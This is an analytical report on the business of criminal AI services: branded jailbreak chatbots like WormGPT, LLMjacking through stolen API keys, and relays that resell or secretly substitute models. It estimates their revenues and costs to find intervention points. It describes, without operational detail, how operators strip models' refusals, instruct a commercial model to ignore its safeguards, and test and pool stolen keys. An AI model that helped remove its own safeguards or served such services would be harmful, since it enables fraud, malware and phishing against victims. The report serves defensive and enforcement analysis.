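# The costs of criminal AI services and which interventions raise them

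## What criminal AI services sell and how to account for their costs

A criminal model service is a business that sells the use of AI models for crime, or sells access to models that it obtained by theft or fraud. Some of these businesses offer chatbots that will write malicious software or phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords and money. Others sell ordinary access to well-known commercial models at a steep discount, which they can afford because someone else pays the AI company's bill. Both kinds of business have customers, suppliers, prices and overheads. With rough figures for these, an outsider can estimate what a service earns and work out which of its costs an AI provider, a payment company or a police force can raise.

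### How AI companies charge for their models

Most of these models are large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers measure their use in tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. A developer who builds a model into other software usually pays per token, at one rate for the text the model reads (input) and a higher rate for the text it writes (output). Each request the software sends includes an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify the account to charge. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) compares the key to a credit card number, because anyone who has it can spend on the account.

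*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for the cloud security company Sysdig, calculates a worst-case bill for the owner of a hijacked cloud account. Anthropic's Claude 2 then cost $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens, or $0.016 on average for a user who sends and receives equal amounts. Amazon's cloud service let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. Running at that limit cost $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, so a thief who did it in four regions at once would cost the account's owner $46,080 a day. Multiplying tokens by list price still works as a way to estimate the cost, though the model and its prices are out of date and few thieves will hit the limit around the clock. The result is measured in official dollars, each of which is the amount of model use that would cost one dollar at the provider's list price. A stolen key used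 to run up a $5,000 bill therefore provided 5,000 official dollars of use, whatever price the thief sold it for.

Private users more often pay a flat subscription, a fixed monthly fee for use up to some limit. Heavy users pay far less this way than they would at per-token rates. Qian (2026), who studied the resale of American models in China, describes resellers who exploit this difference by buying one $200-a-month Claude subscription and dividing it among several people.

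Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The developer doesn't charge by usage and has no user account to close. Users pay for computing hardware instead, and Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, says that larger models, which generally give better results, need more of it. Commercial providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the right skills can train an open-weight model to stop refusing and share the altered files. People in the field call such models "uncensored".

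### Four sources of model use

Criminal AI services are best sorted by where they get access to a model, because the source determines what the operator has to keep buying.

Some operators use stolen API keys and cloud passwords, which thieves collect from public code, misconfigured servers and infected computers. The victim pays for whatever the buyers use. This is known as LLMjacking. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through compromised credentials, programming interfaces or exposed endpoints, so the term also covers the use of a company's own AI server left open to the internet.

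Other operators use farmed or shared accounts. People farm accounts by opening them in bulk, often under false identities, to collect free credits or resell access. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a reseller that hoarded the $100 bonus credits Amazon's cloud service offers. Such resellers normally use a relay, a server that forwards customers' requests to the AI provider through accounts the customers do not own.

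An operator can also host an open-weight model with its refusals removed and charge for access. The server is usually the main expense, though attackers can hijack servers too. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes a suspected China-linked espionage group that installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into.

Branded criminal chatbots are advertised for crime under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT. The brand name is a poor guide to the underlying model. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues obtained samples of nine such services in 2023, buying seven of them. They tried to identify each service's model from its source code or, if they didn't have the code, from its network traffic. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT's documentation pointed to an uncensored version of Meta's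 Llama 2. In other cases the researchers found only clues. For costing purposes, a branded chatbot is therefore a wrapper around one of the other three sources, and the analyst has to find out which.

Some of these services have no model at all. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access. After long negotiation, the seller of FraudGPT gave researchers at Cisco Talos a login that did not work, then asked them for cryptocurrency to buy a way past the login page.

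### From WormGPT to organised resale

Branded chatbots were the first criminal AI services. Lin and colleagues gathered 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 that advertised a total of 14 criminal AI services. The earliest with a known date went on sale in April 2023, and WormGPT followed in July.

LLMjacking got its name on May 6, 2024, when Brucato described one such attack. The intruders had entered a system through a known software flaw, copied its cloud credentials and run a script to check which of ten AI services the credentials worked on. He also found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that lets many people use a pool of accounts without seeing the keys. This suggested that the intruders meant to sell access, although he acknowledged that they might have wanted the models' output as training data.

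Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* documents a campaign that, by early 2026, was openly reselling hijacked access through a commercial marketplace. According to Morin, the people behind it scanned the internet for exposed AI servers, tested what each one could do, and sold the access over Telegram and Discord. In October Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reported that the security company Bitsight had found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that ran on stolen keys, which made stolen access an input to another criminal product as well as a product in its own right.

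### Who buys

Criminals who want a model without refusals are the obvious customers, and the branded chatbots advertise to them directly, promising malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. Cisco Talos compared those advertised features with Anthropic's figures on ordinary use and concluded that criminals want models for programming, writing and research, much as everyone else does. A stolen key gives the buyer a stronger model than most people can run at home, and the key's owner is billed for it, but the buyer still has to get past the provider's safeguards. The key also hides the buyer, because investigators who trace an attack to a hijacked account find the account's rightful owner, a problem Kirk raises.

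A second group only wants cheap access to AI models. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) analysed prompts sent through stolen Amazon cloud credentials and found that about 95% were role-playing conversations, mostly adult ones. That number probably overstates the share of harmless use in the market, because Sysdig could read the prompts only of intruders who had not checked whether the account was keeping logs, and serious criminals are presumably more careful. Still, it is good evidence that many end users have no interest in hacking. Kirk found resellers with professional-looking websites and discounts of 70% to 90%, and thinks some buyers do not immediately realise that they are breaching the provider's terms.

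The remaining buyers are developers in countries where the providers do not sell. Qian lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the Chinese customers of relays. Sysdig traced one set of prompts to a student at a Russian university who was using stolen credentials to work on a degree project about chatbots. Some customers in this group are much bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. This group of buyers may be the largest because, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, Chinese-language offers appear to outnumber the English-language criminal ones and to operate at a much larger scale.

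### Breach of terms, crime and shared suppliers

Much of this trade breaks a contract without breaking a criminal law. Providers usually respond to a breach of their terms of service by closing the account, and occasionally by suing. They can close the account whether or not the breach is a crime, but the police can act only if it is. Sharing a subscription or reselling unused quota is generally just a breach of contract. Paying with a stolen card is fraud, and using a stolen key normally falls under laws against unauthorised access to computers. Whether someone could be prosecuted for opening a hundred accounts under invented names to collect free credits depends on the country and on what lies the person told. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* makes a similar distinction in the Chinese trade, classing card theft and unauthorised circumvention of China's internet controls as illegal,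 and other dealings as ones that may only violate terms of service. Qian notes that China forbids AI services that have not gone through registration and a security assessment, so a relay there can be illegal at home even if it only breaks a contract abroad.

The buyers nevertheless share suppliers. A relay operator needs a large pool of working accounts and has little reason to care where each one came from. Qian reports that accounts opened with stolen cards can enter the same pools as farmed and shared ones, at almost no cost to the operator. She could not establish how common this is, but thinks the two markets probably share some infrastructure and personnel. Anthropic has more direct evidence. It found a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

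Shared software is weaker evidence that two services have a common supplier, because anyone can download the programs involved. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a large number of relays run on a few open-source programs. SOCRadar, another security company, says that two tools published for reselling access also appear in Google's account of a China-linked hacking group.

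If the account pools overlap, spending by students and hobbyists helps keep criminals' suppliers in business. An intervention against those suppliers would then also affect all three groups of buyers, including many people who have committed no crime.

### Crime-as-a-service

Crime-as-a-service is a trade in which specialists sell each other the inputs to a crime, so few people need to run the whole operation. In the relay business, account merchants register accounts in bulk, other firms supply the phone numbers needed to pass sign-up checks, and card merchants arrange payment. The relay operator buys from them and sells to developers, or to smaller resellers who repackage the access. Qian writes that "almost no one operates the full chain." *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's investigators see the same division of labour in LLMjacking,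 between the intruders who break in and the operators of "LLM Mixers", Google's name for gateways that pool stolen access and resell it.

Specialists who trade with each other quote prices, which an outsider can use to reconstruct an operator's accounts. Shutting down one operator leaves its suppliers and customers in place, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. The better target is a chokepoint, an input that many services share and that is slow or expensive to replace. Finding one requires knowing how much each input contributes to the operator's costs.

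### The profit identity

A single equation holds the accounts of any of these services:

Monthly profit = N × [p(1 − f) − u × k] − F

The square brackets contain what the operator keeps from an average customer after payment losses and the cost of model use. Multiplying this amount by the number of customers and subtracting fixed costs gives the month's profit.

This example uses an invented service that sells unlimited access for $60 a month. The price is based on a real case reported in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), in which Google found a reseller charging about that much while pushing almost $1 million of model costs onto a victim. The other values are illustrative.

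| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Paying customers | 200 |
| p | Monthly price per customer | $60 |
| f | Share of revenue lost in payment | 0.10 |
| u | Official dollars each customer uses in a month | 200 |
| k | Access cost: what the operator pays per official dollar | $0.10 |
| F | Fixed monthly costs | $2,000 |

Each customer pays $60, but the operator loses a tenth of that to fees, reversed payments and frozen funds, and receives $54. Each customer's usage is worth $200 at list price and costs the operator $0.10 per list-price dollar, or $20, which leaves $34. Two hundred customers therefore yield $6,800, or $4,800 after $2,000 in fixed costs. Their usage adds up to 200 × $200 = $40,000 at list price on the accounts behind the service, more than eight times the operator's profit, so a victim's bill is a poor guide to what the criminal earned.

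The access cost k needs the most care because operators rarely pay it per official dollar. If an operator buys a stolen key for $50 and gets 500 official dollars of use from it before the provider revokes it, k is $50 ÷ 500, or $0.10. If the provider revokes the key after 250 official dollars, k doubles to $0.20 and the monthly profit falls from $4,800 to $800, even though the price of keys has not changed. For a self-hosted model, k is the computing cost of producing what a provider would sell for one dollar. Server rent that the operator owes regardless of use belongs only in F.

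The value of u is an average, and on a flat plan it can hide large differences in use between customers. At these numbers, a customer who uses more than 540 official dollars a month costs more than the $54 they pay, so the operator depends on lighter users to cover the loss. Sellers who charge by use avoid this problem. Qian gives a usual relay price of 1 yuan, roughly $0.14, per official dollar. For a seller charging that price, p is $0.14 × u, and heavy customers are profitable as long as k stays low enough.

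Fixed costs include hosting and promotion, say $700 and $800 a month, and the expected loss from enforcement. An operator with a 2% chance each month of losing $25,000 in seized money and equipment has an expected loss of $500 a month, which brings the total to the $2,000 in the table. In most months the operator loses nothing to seizures, but the $500 should still be counted because it is the part of F that police can change.

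Some practices require adjustments to this accounting. A relay operator may secretly send requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose, which lowers the true cost of serving that customer. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real margin by selling logs of customers' conversations. Nobody has verified how common that is, but where it happens, the accounting must include that income alongside p, and a service that seems to sell below cost may be quite profitable. When a seller takes the money and delivers nothing, as the FraudGPT seller did to Lin and colleagues, u is zero and raising k has no effect.

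## Estimating what a service earns: prices, customers and trust

The price p is the easiest term in the profit identity to find, because a seller has to advertise it. The number of customers N is much harder to find. An outsider can estimate it from a leaked database, the seller's own claims or the payments that reach a known cryptocurrency address, and these estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more for a single service.

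### Advertised prices

Even p takes some work to estimate. Unit 42 recorded four plans for WormGPT 4, a chatbot that went on sale in September 2025: $50 for a month, $110 for three months, $175 for a year and $220 for life. Multiplying the number of customers by $50 assumes that they all pay the highest monthly rate. A customer on the three-month plan pays about $37 a month, and one on the annual plan pays less than $15. A lifetime customer pays once, but every request they send afterwards costs the operator money. Since $220 is less than the price of four and a half months at the monthly rate, the lifetime plan suits a seller who expects buyers to lose interest quickly or doesn't expect to be in business for long.

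An advertised price also does not prove that anyone paid it. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio criticised estimates of the trade in stolen card numbers that relied on sellers' advertisements. The security company Symantec had added up asking prices to reach $163 million, then put the cards' potential worth at $5.3 billion, but neither figure measured sales. Researchers who did count sales, from a spam campaign of 350 million emails, found 28 purchases worth $2,731.88. The security company Rapid7, in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), is similarly cautious about AI services, whose prices change with takedowns, fraud and rebranding.

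### What the first chatbots sold and earned

The study by Lin and colleagues is a good record of the market's first year, but only 14 of the 212 malicious services it counted charged money. The other 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people build and share chatbots. A revenue estimate that treated all 212 as sellers would therefore start out about fifteen times too high. The researchers found the free chatbots by searching those sites for 73 keywords, which returned 749 candidates, and narrowing the list with software that flags unsafe text. They then sent each remaining chatbot a set of harmful requests, three times each, and kept any that gave at least one usable answer.

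Nearly all of these chatbots depended on a commercial AI company. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ran 174 of the 198 free ones. Among the paid services, the source code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT called two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. Three services hid their model, so the researchers trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models to identify models by their writing style. The classifier had a precision and recall of 0.87 in tests, and it attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003 and EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5. When OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working.

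Prices ran from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month, and they were a poor guide to quality. One of the tests measured how often a request for malicious code produced code that would compile, meaning that a computer could at least turn it into a program:

| Service | Price in 2023 | Requests yielding code that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% |
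| Evil-GPT | $10 once | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | 52% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% |

Code that compiles does not necessarily work. The researchers also asked the services for programs that would exploit two known software flaws, and none of the 22 that compiled worked against the vulnerable system. In a survey of 83 people, respondents recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5.

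Lin and colleagues also traced some of WormGPT's income. They identified one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that the seller used, counted 84 incoming payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and reported revenue of $28,325. That total looks wrong, probably because they used the price of a single coin in each currency without multiplying it by the amount received. They valued the 0.241 bitcoin received at $26,783, when a whole bitcoin cost roughly $25,000 to $30,000, and the 2.41 ether at $1,542, about the price of one ether. At the market prices of the time, the payments came to between $10,000 and $12,000, or around $6,000 a month. The corrected total is also more consistent with WormGPT's advertised price of €109 a month, since it gives an average payment of $120 to $140 instead of $337.

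Other ways of estimating the same service's revenue give much larger figures. Krebs on Security (2023) reported licence prices of €500 to €5,000 and interviewed WormGPT's developer, who said that roughly 200 customers had paid. At those prices, 200 customers would have paid between €100,000 and €1 million in total. If each had paid for only one month, the total would have been €21,800. The traced payments are a minimum, since the seller may have had other addresses, but they are the only figure here based on recorded transactions.

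According to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), the developer announced the project's closure on 8 August 2023, but the traced payments continued for another five weeks, so some customers may have paid and received nothing.

### What has changed since 2023

The models behind the early chatbots are obsolete, so an analyst can learn little from the 2023 test scores about what a buyer gets today. Sellers have continued to wrap other developers' models. SOCRadar reports that researchers at the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold as WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other on Grok, xAI's commercial model, with instructions to ignore its safeguards.

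Branded chatbots also face more competition from free products. Unit 42 describes one, KawaiiGPT, whose creator reports more than 500 registered users. Rapid7 finds that free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services are often the default at the cheap end of the market, and it calls many of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services. Rapid7 also reports that professional-grade systems still sell for thousands of dollars.

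More capable criminals can use mainstream products. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) covers VoidLink, a set of malicious tools that a single developer built with a commercial AI coding tool. It was so well made that analysts first took it for the work of a coordinated team. Someone who can do that has little reason to pay for WormGPT, and this limits what sellers can charge for a branded chatbot.

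### The WormGPT leak of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 a user of BreachForums, a forum for trading stolen data, posted what they said was the full customer database of a WormGPT website. It reportedly held email addresses, payment data and subscription records for more than 19,000 users. The site's operators have not confirmed the leak. Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that the news site Cybernews thought a sample looked consistent with real user records.

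The site is almost certainly not the 2023 product. SOCRadar found no verifiable connection between it and the original developer, and anyone can use the name. The prices attached to the leak are also doubtful. Rankiteo's *WormGPT* (2026), an automated summary of the Cybernews report, lists them as $50 a month or $220 for life. Those are the prices of WormGPT 4, which Unit 42 distinguished from other sites using the name. By December 2026 the leaked site was advertising $99 per billing cycle or $199 for life, according to TrustMRR's *WormGPT*, an entry in an online directory of start-ups' revenue. The site may have changed its prices, or someone may have matched the database to the wrong price list.

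The reported prices are still good enough to show how much depends on the share of users who paid. The shares in this table are assumptions:

| Share of 19,000 users who pay | Paying users | Monthly revenue if all pay $50 a month | Total revenue if all paid $220 once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 38 | $1,900 | $8,360 |
| 1% | 190 | $9,500 | $41,800 |
| 5% | 950 | $47,500 | $209,000 |
| 20% | 3,800 | $190,000 | $836,000 |
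| 100% | 19,000 | $950,000 | $4,180,000 |

The last row shows the result of mistakenly treating every registered user reported in headlines as a current subscriber. A user table normally keeps every account ever opened, including duplicates and the accounts of people who looked around and left, free-trial users, former customers, and a fair number of journalists and security researchers. The number of current subscribers can therefore fall while the table keeps growing. The lifetime payments in the final column are made only once, so they can't be multiplied by the number of months the service has been running.

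As a rough check, TrustMRR showed 41 active subscriptions for the site on 1 December 2026, equal to about 0.2% of the users in the alleged leak. At $99 each, they would bring in $4,059 per billing cycle. The count comes from the site's account with Stripe, a card-payment company, so it misses anyone who paid in cryptocurrency or bought lifetime access. It is also questionable because it was exactly 41 in July, when TrustMRR described the checkout as taking only cryptocurrency and selling no subscriptions. But the owner was trying to sell the business in July and had an incentive to make it look busy. Revenue of a few thousand dollars a month is therefore more believable than hundreds of thousands, though a large cryptocurrency income could change that.

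The leaked WormGPT sample reportedly includes the amounts that users paid. An investigator with lawful access to it could add them up instead of guessing at shares, and the total would replace the whole table above. A similar calculation was possible for WeLeakInfo, a defunct service that sold access to stolen passwords, after a hacker took over its Stripe account in 2021 and leaked the contents, including customers' payment histories. The headline customer counts from that leak differed by a factor of two. Krebs on Security (2021) reported nearly 24,000 customers, while Have I Been Pwned's *WeLeakInfo Data Breach* counted almost 12,000 unique email addresses belonging to people who had paid by card. Adding up the payments avoids this problem because the total doesn't depend on how anyone counts the customers.

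### Test purchases

Buying from a service shows whether the seller delivers and often which model the service uses. It can also reveal the address that receives the money, which an investigator can use to start tracing revenue. It doesn't show how many other customers the service has.

Lin and colleagues paid for ten services and never received three of them. The rate may be higher or lower for ordinary buyers. The seller of DarkBERT refused to deal with the researchers after they asked about its capabilities, apparently suspecting who they were. Swindlers have no reason to turn researchers away, so test buyers may meet more of them than regular customers do. The quality scores are biased the other way, making the services on offer look better than they are, because researchers can only test the ones that deliver.

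SOCRadar had more success in 2026 buying from a site that used the WormGPT name. The company paid in cryptocurrency and received access through the messaging app Telegram within about an hour. The chatbot complied with every request but performed poorly. Anybody could find its program for recording a victim's keystrokes on the web, and its ransomware hardly worked. A human operator had to step in to take the payment, which is a cost to the seller that price lists don't show.

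### Why distrust costs money

A buyer who might receive nothing will not pay the full value of a working service. The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how this can destroy a market, using the example of used cars, where only the seller knows which cars are bad ("lemons").

Suppose sellers own products of varying quality, whose worth to them is spread evenly between nothing and $100. Each seller will accept any price above what their product is worth to them, and buyers value every product at one and a half times that amount. If buyers could see the quality, every product could sell at a price that suited both sides. Because they can't, all products must sell at a single price, say $60. At that price, only people whose products are worth less than $60 to them will sell. Those products are worth $30 on average to their sellers and $45 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $60. If the price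 drops to $45, the owners of the better products withdraw, the average falls again, and buyers will pay only $33.75. This continues until nobody trades.

Herley and Florêncio applied this to the chatrooms where criminals sold stolen card numbers in the 2000s. They wanted to explain why cards with thousands of dollars of available credit sold for as little as 50 cents. Much of their answer was the "ripper", a seller who takes the money and delivers nothing or sells the same card to several people. The risk of meeting one acts as a tax on every sale. Criminals who work repeatedly with partners they know can avoid this tax, so the valuable business moves into closed groups, leaving newcomers and the people who cheat them in the open market.

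The tax is easy to estimate for the invented service in the previous section, which had 200 customers paying $60 a month and made a monthly profit of $4,800. Suppose three sellers in ten deliver nothing, as in the test purchases from 2023, and buyers can't tell which ones. A buyer who values a working service at $60 should then offer no more than 0.7 × $60, or $42. After payment losses the operator receives $37.80, spends $20 on model use and keeps $17.80. Across 200 customers, and after $2,000 of fixed costs, the monthly profit is $1,560. Fraud by other sellers therefore costs this operator $3,240 a month, more than hosting, promotion and expected seizures combined. This effect of distrust on profits is also why police sometimes try to spread it in such markets.

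### What sellers spend on reputation

A seller who can prove that the service works recovers some of that money, and can afford to spend up to the amount recovered on the proof. This spending is easy to miss because it is spread across the accounts.

With escrow, a third party, such as the forum's administrators, holds the buyer's money until the buyer confirms delivery. The seller pays a commission, which belongs in f, and waits longer to be paid. Escrow works better for a one-off sale than for a subscription, since a chatbot can stop working the day after the administrators release the money.

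Free trials use model access that the operator has to pay for. Suppose ten people try a service for each one who subscribes, and each trial uses access officially priced at $5. If the operator pays $0.10 per official dollar, the trials cost $5 per new subscriber, much less than an $18 discount. WormGPT 4 offers a trial, and the seller of XXXGPT ran a free demonstration on Poe in breach of the site's rules. Lin and colleagues found the demonstration still operating after eight months. Selling in small quantities serves much the same purpose as a trial, since a buyer who doubted DarkGPT could test it for 78 cents.

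Forum standing takes the longest to acquire. WormGPT's seller had opened an account on HackForums in January 2021 and sold malicious software there for months before launching the chatbot, while most competing sellers had registered after February 2023 and did little except advertise. A seller who cheats loses the standing of an old account, but that risk protects buyers only while the seller plans to stay. The researchers paid WormGPT's seller, who had the longest record of any in the study, and received nothing, perhaps because the project was already closing.

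Bad reviews do sellers little harm, and buyers have to know where to find them. Lin and colleagues saw no reports of fraud on the pages where sellers advertised, but they found complaints about WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD in discussions elsewhere.

### Do bad sellers really drive out good ones?

Taken literally, Akerlof's model predicts that this market would not exist, yet people have been selling criminal chatbots since 2023. The number of advertisements is weak evidence for or against a real market, because an abandoned advertisement looks just like an active one. Of the 25 advertisements that Lin and colleagues collected, 24 were still online in March 2024, when only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked. The payments to WormGPT's addresses are better evidence that real buyers exist. Rapid7 is sceptical about the brands but also concludes that the demand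 is real.

The market survives partly because a chatbot is easier to judge than a stolen card. A buyer needs to be the only person using a stolen card but can't check that. Other users don't matter to a chatbot's buyer, who can see within minutes whether it answers. Small first purchases and monthly renewals therefore protect buyers effectively. Reviews also seem to have been somewhat informative. The four services with consistently good reviews in 2023 were Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT. All four delivered when the researchers tried them, and three were among the better performers at writing code.

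Still, the argument describes the revenue well. Herley and Florêncio expected open criminal markets to persist, but to be busy, full of beginners and worth very little. A chatbot covered by over a hundred news outlets fits that description, since its known payment addresses took in about $6,000 a month. Brand names make matters worse because nobody can stop a competitor from using them, so a seller who built an excellent WormGPT today would share the name's reputation with every bad one.

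### Selling a cheaper model under an expensive name

It is hard for buyers to tell which model a chatbot's answer came from. This matters most for relays, because access to a particular model is all they sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited such services, which they call "shadow APIs". They found 17 by searching the published code of research papers for addresses used in place of an AI company's own. These services appeared in 187 papers, and the operators of 15 of the services could not be identified from public information.

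The researchers then tested three popular services in depth between September and December 2025. They bought eight models from each, making 24 combinations of service and model. To check whether each model was the one advertised, they used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into numbers and finds the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and another three matched the right model only loosely.

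LLMmap makes mistakes, but too few to explain this result. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on honest and dishonest services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false positive on average. The tool is less reliable at identifying which model has replaced the real one. It matched two services' GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet both scored within eight percentage points of the real GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. A model that small should have done far worse. The services may have switched models between tests, or the substitute may have been a different model.

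The most alarming result came from a benchmark drawn from American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly when the researchers bought access from Google, but about 37% when they bought it from any of the three services. The model had passed the fingerprint check on all three, and the researchers suspect that the services were running the real Gemini with its reasoning switched off or cut short. This saves money because providers charge for the text a model produces while it reasons. An identity check alone therefore can't establish that customers are getting what they paid for.

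Across the 24 combinations, the price relative to the official one did not predict how much accuracy was lost, though a sample this small, from only three sellers, could easily miss a moderate relationship. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini and returned answers that matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The two models score within two points of each other on a test of graduate-level science questions, so a customer who tried a few such questions would not have noticed a difference. But on competition mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scores 14% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3%.

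In the profit identity, substitution lowers k. Suppose the operator of the invented service secretly sends half of all requests to a model that costs $0.01 per official dollar of the advertised model's use. The average access cost falls from $0.10 to $0.055, the cost of serving a customer falls from $20 to $11, and the monthly profit rises from $4,800 to $6,600. The operator earns less than before only if at least 42 of the 200 customers notice and leave. Customers with demanding work will notice first, and few who use the model for conversation or simple code will notice.

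Customers have begun to check whether a service supplies the model it advertises. Zhang and colleagues report that independent websites now test for this, and that several sellers display badges saying they have passed. A badge that a seller awards itself is no more reliable than any other advertisement. An independent test is more useful, but it shows only what the service supplied when it was tested, and four of the 17 services had closed before the researchers finished writing.

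Substitution saves operators more money when an intervention makes access more expensive. At an access cost of $0.10, replacing half the requests saves the operator $9 per customer each month. If revoked keys push the cost to $0.20, the same substitution saves $19. Some operators will then keep their prices the same and supply a worse product, so an analyst who watches only advertised prices will miss the intervention's effect.

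## Costing stolen keys and hijacked accounts

The examples so far use an assumed access cost of $0.10 for each dollar of model use at official prices. For a service that runs on stolen keys, this cost depends on the price of a working key and how much use the operator gets from it before someone shuts it off. Published figures for use are plentiful because victims complain about their bills, but almost no key prices are published, so an analyst has to infer them from other evidence.

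### From leak to revocation

Besides searching public code and misconfigured servers, thieves get keys through phishing and from website code that exposes the keys to visitors, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). They also use infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins and other secrets from infected computers. Google's investigators found that thieves most often got in with stolen general cloud credentials. According to Unit 42, a thief who steals a developer account with enough privileges can create new keys, so one theft can supply several.

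Stolen data is plentiful, but most of it is useless to an AI reseller. In December, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the theft took only ten days. Someone then has to find out which credentials still work and which models they can reach, which can be done very quickly. In October, an attacker slipped credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a tool that developers use to connect their software to AI models. The infected version was online for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials opened. Programs called checkers automate such tests. Kirk found vendors advertising them alongside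 stolen session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in to a website.

Tested keys go to brokers or straight to relay operators. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a forum seller who offered brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A relay operator adds the keys to a pool, and Unit 42 has handled cases in which this happened within minutes of the theft. Customers use the pooled keys until the owners or the provider revoke them, and the operator then has to find replacements. Microsoft has sued one network in this trade, which it calls Storm-2139.

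| Stage | Who does the work | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| Leak or infection | Infostealer operators, intruders, people who search public code | They sell stolen data in bulk, often by weekly or monthly subscription |
| Validity check | The thief, a broker or the relay operator | Sellers of checkers, and anyone who can charge more for a tested key |
| Sale | Access brokers | The broker keeps the difference between the buying and selling price |
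| Pooling | Relay operators | Customers pay the operator a subscription or a price per use |
| Use | Customers and smaller resellers | The AI provider bills the victim |
| Revocation | The victim or the provider | Nobody |

One group can do several of these jobs. An operator who steals keys instead of buying them pays no broker, but the keys still cost either the time and tools used to steal them or the money another relay would have paid for them.

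### The access cost of a stolen key

Suppose an operator pays a for a working key, customers draw b official dollars of use from it each day, and it lasts d days. The key provides b × d official dollars in total, so each one costs the operator:

k = a / (b × d)

The $50 key in the earlier example provided 500 official dollars at $0.10 each, which could mean $100 of use a day for five days. Halving the daily use or the lifetime doubles k, and so does doubling the key's price.

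The price a is the price of a working key. If keys cost $10 each and only one in five works, a working key costs $50, plus the cost of testing all five. The lifetime d starts when criminals first use the key, which can be months after it leaked. The daily yield b is the amount that customers actually use, which can't exceed the limits on the victim's account but can easily be lower. The invented service with 200 customers uses $40,000 a month at list price, or about $1,330 a day. If its operator gets a key that could supply $20,000 a day, most of that capacity is worth nothing unless the operator can find more customers or sell the surplus to another relay.

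### How much use a stolen key provides

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, documented a theft of its own credits in unusual detail. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app written with AI help. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login page, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. Attackers found the server, obtained a METR key for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, or about $28,600 a day.

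METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it the credits. This also helps explain why the key kept working for three weeks. METR received no bill that might have alarmed it, and keys of that kind could not be given a spending limit at the time. Its staff were also used to very high token use and strange error messages, which its ordinary work produces.

A small company notices a stolen key sooner. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month on AI services. A thief ran up $82,000 on their account in about two days in February. The thief took more per day than in METR's case, but less than a seventh as much in total.

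People hear about cases like these because the sums are so large. The best evidence on more ordinary keys comes from Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025), which captured the statistics page of a relay that sold access to a pool of stolen keys. The page listed 36 keys and covered the 4.6 days since the relay last restarted. In that time, customers sent 132,651 requests and used 2.2 billion tokens, which the relay's software valued at $21,868.

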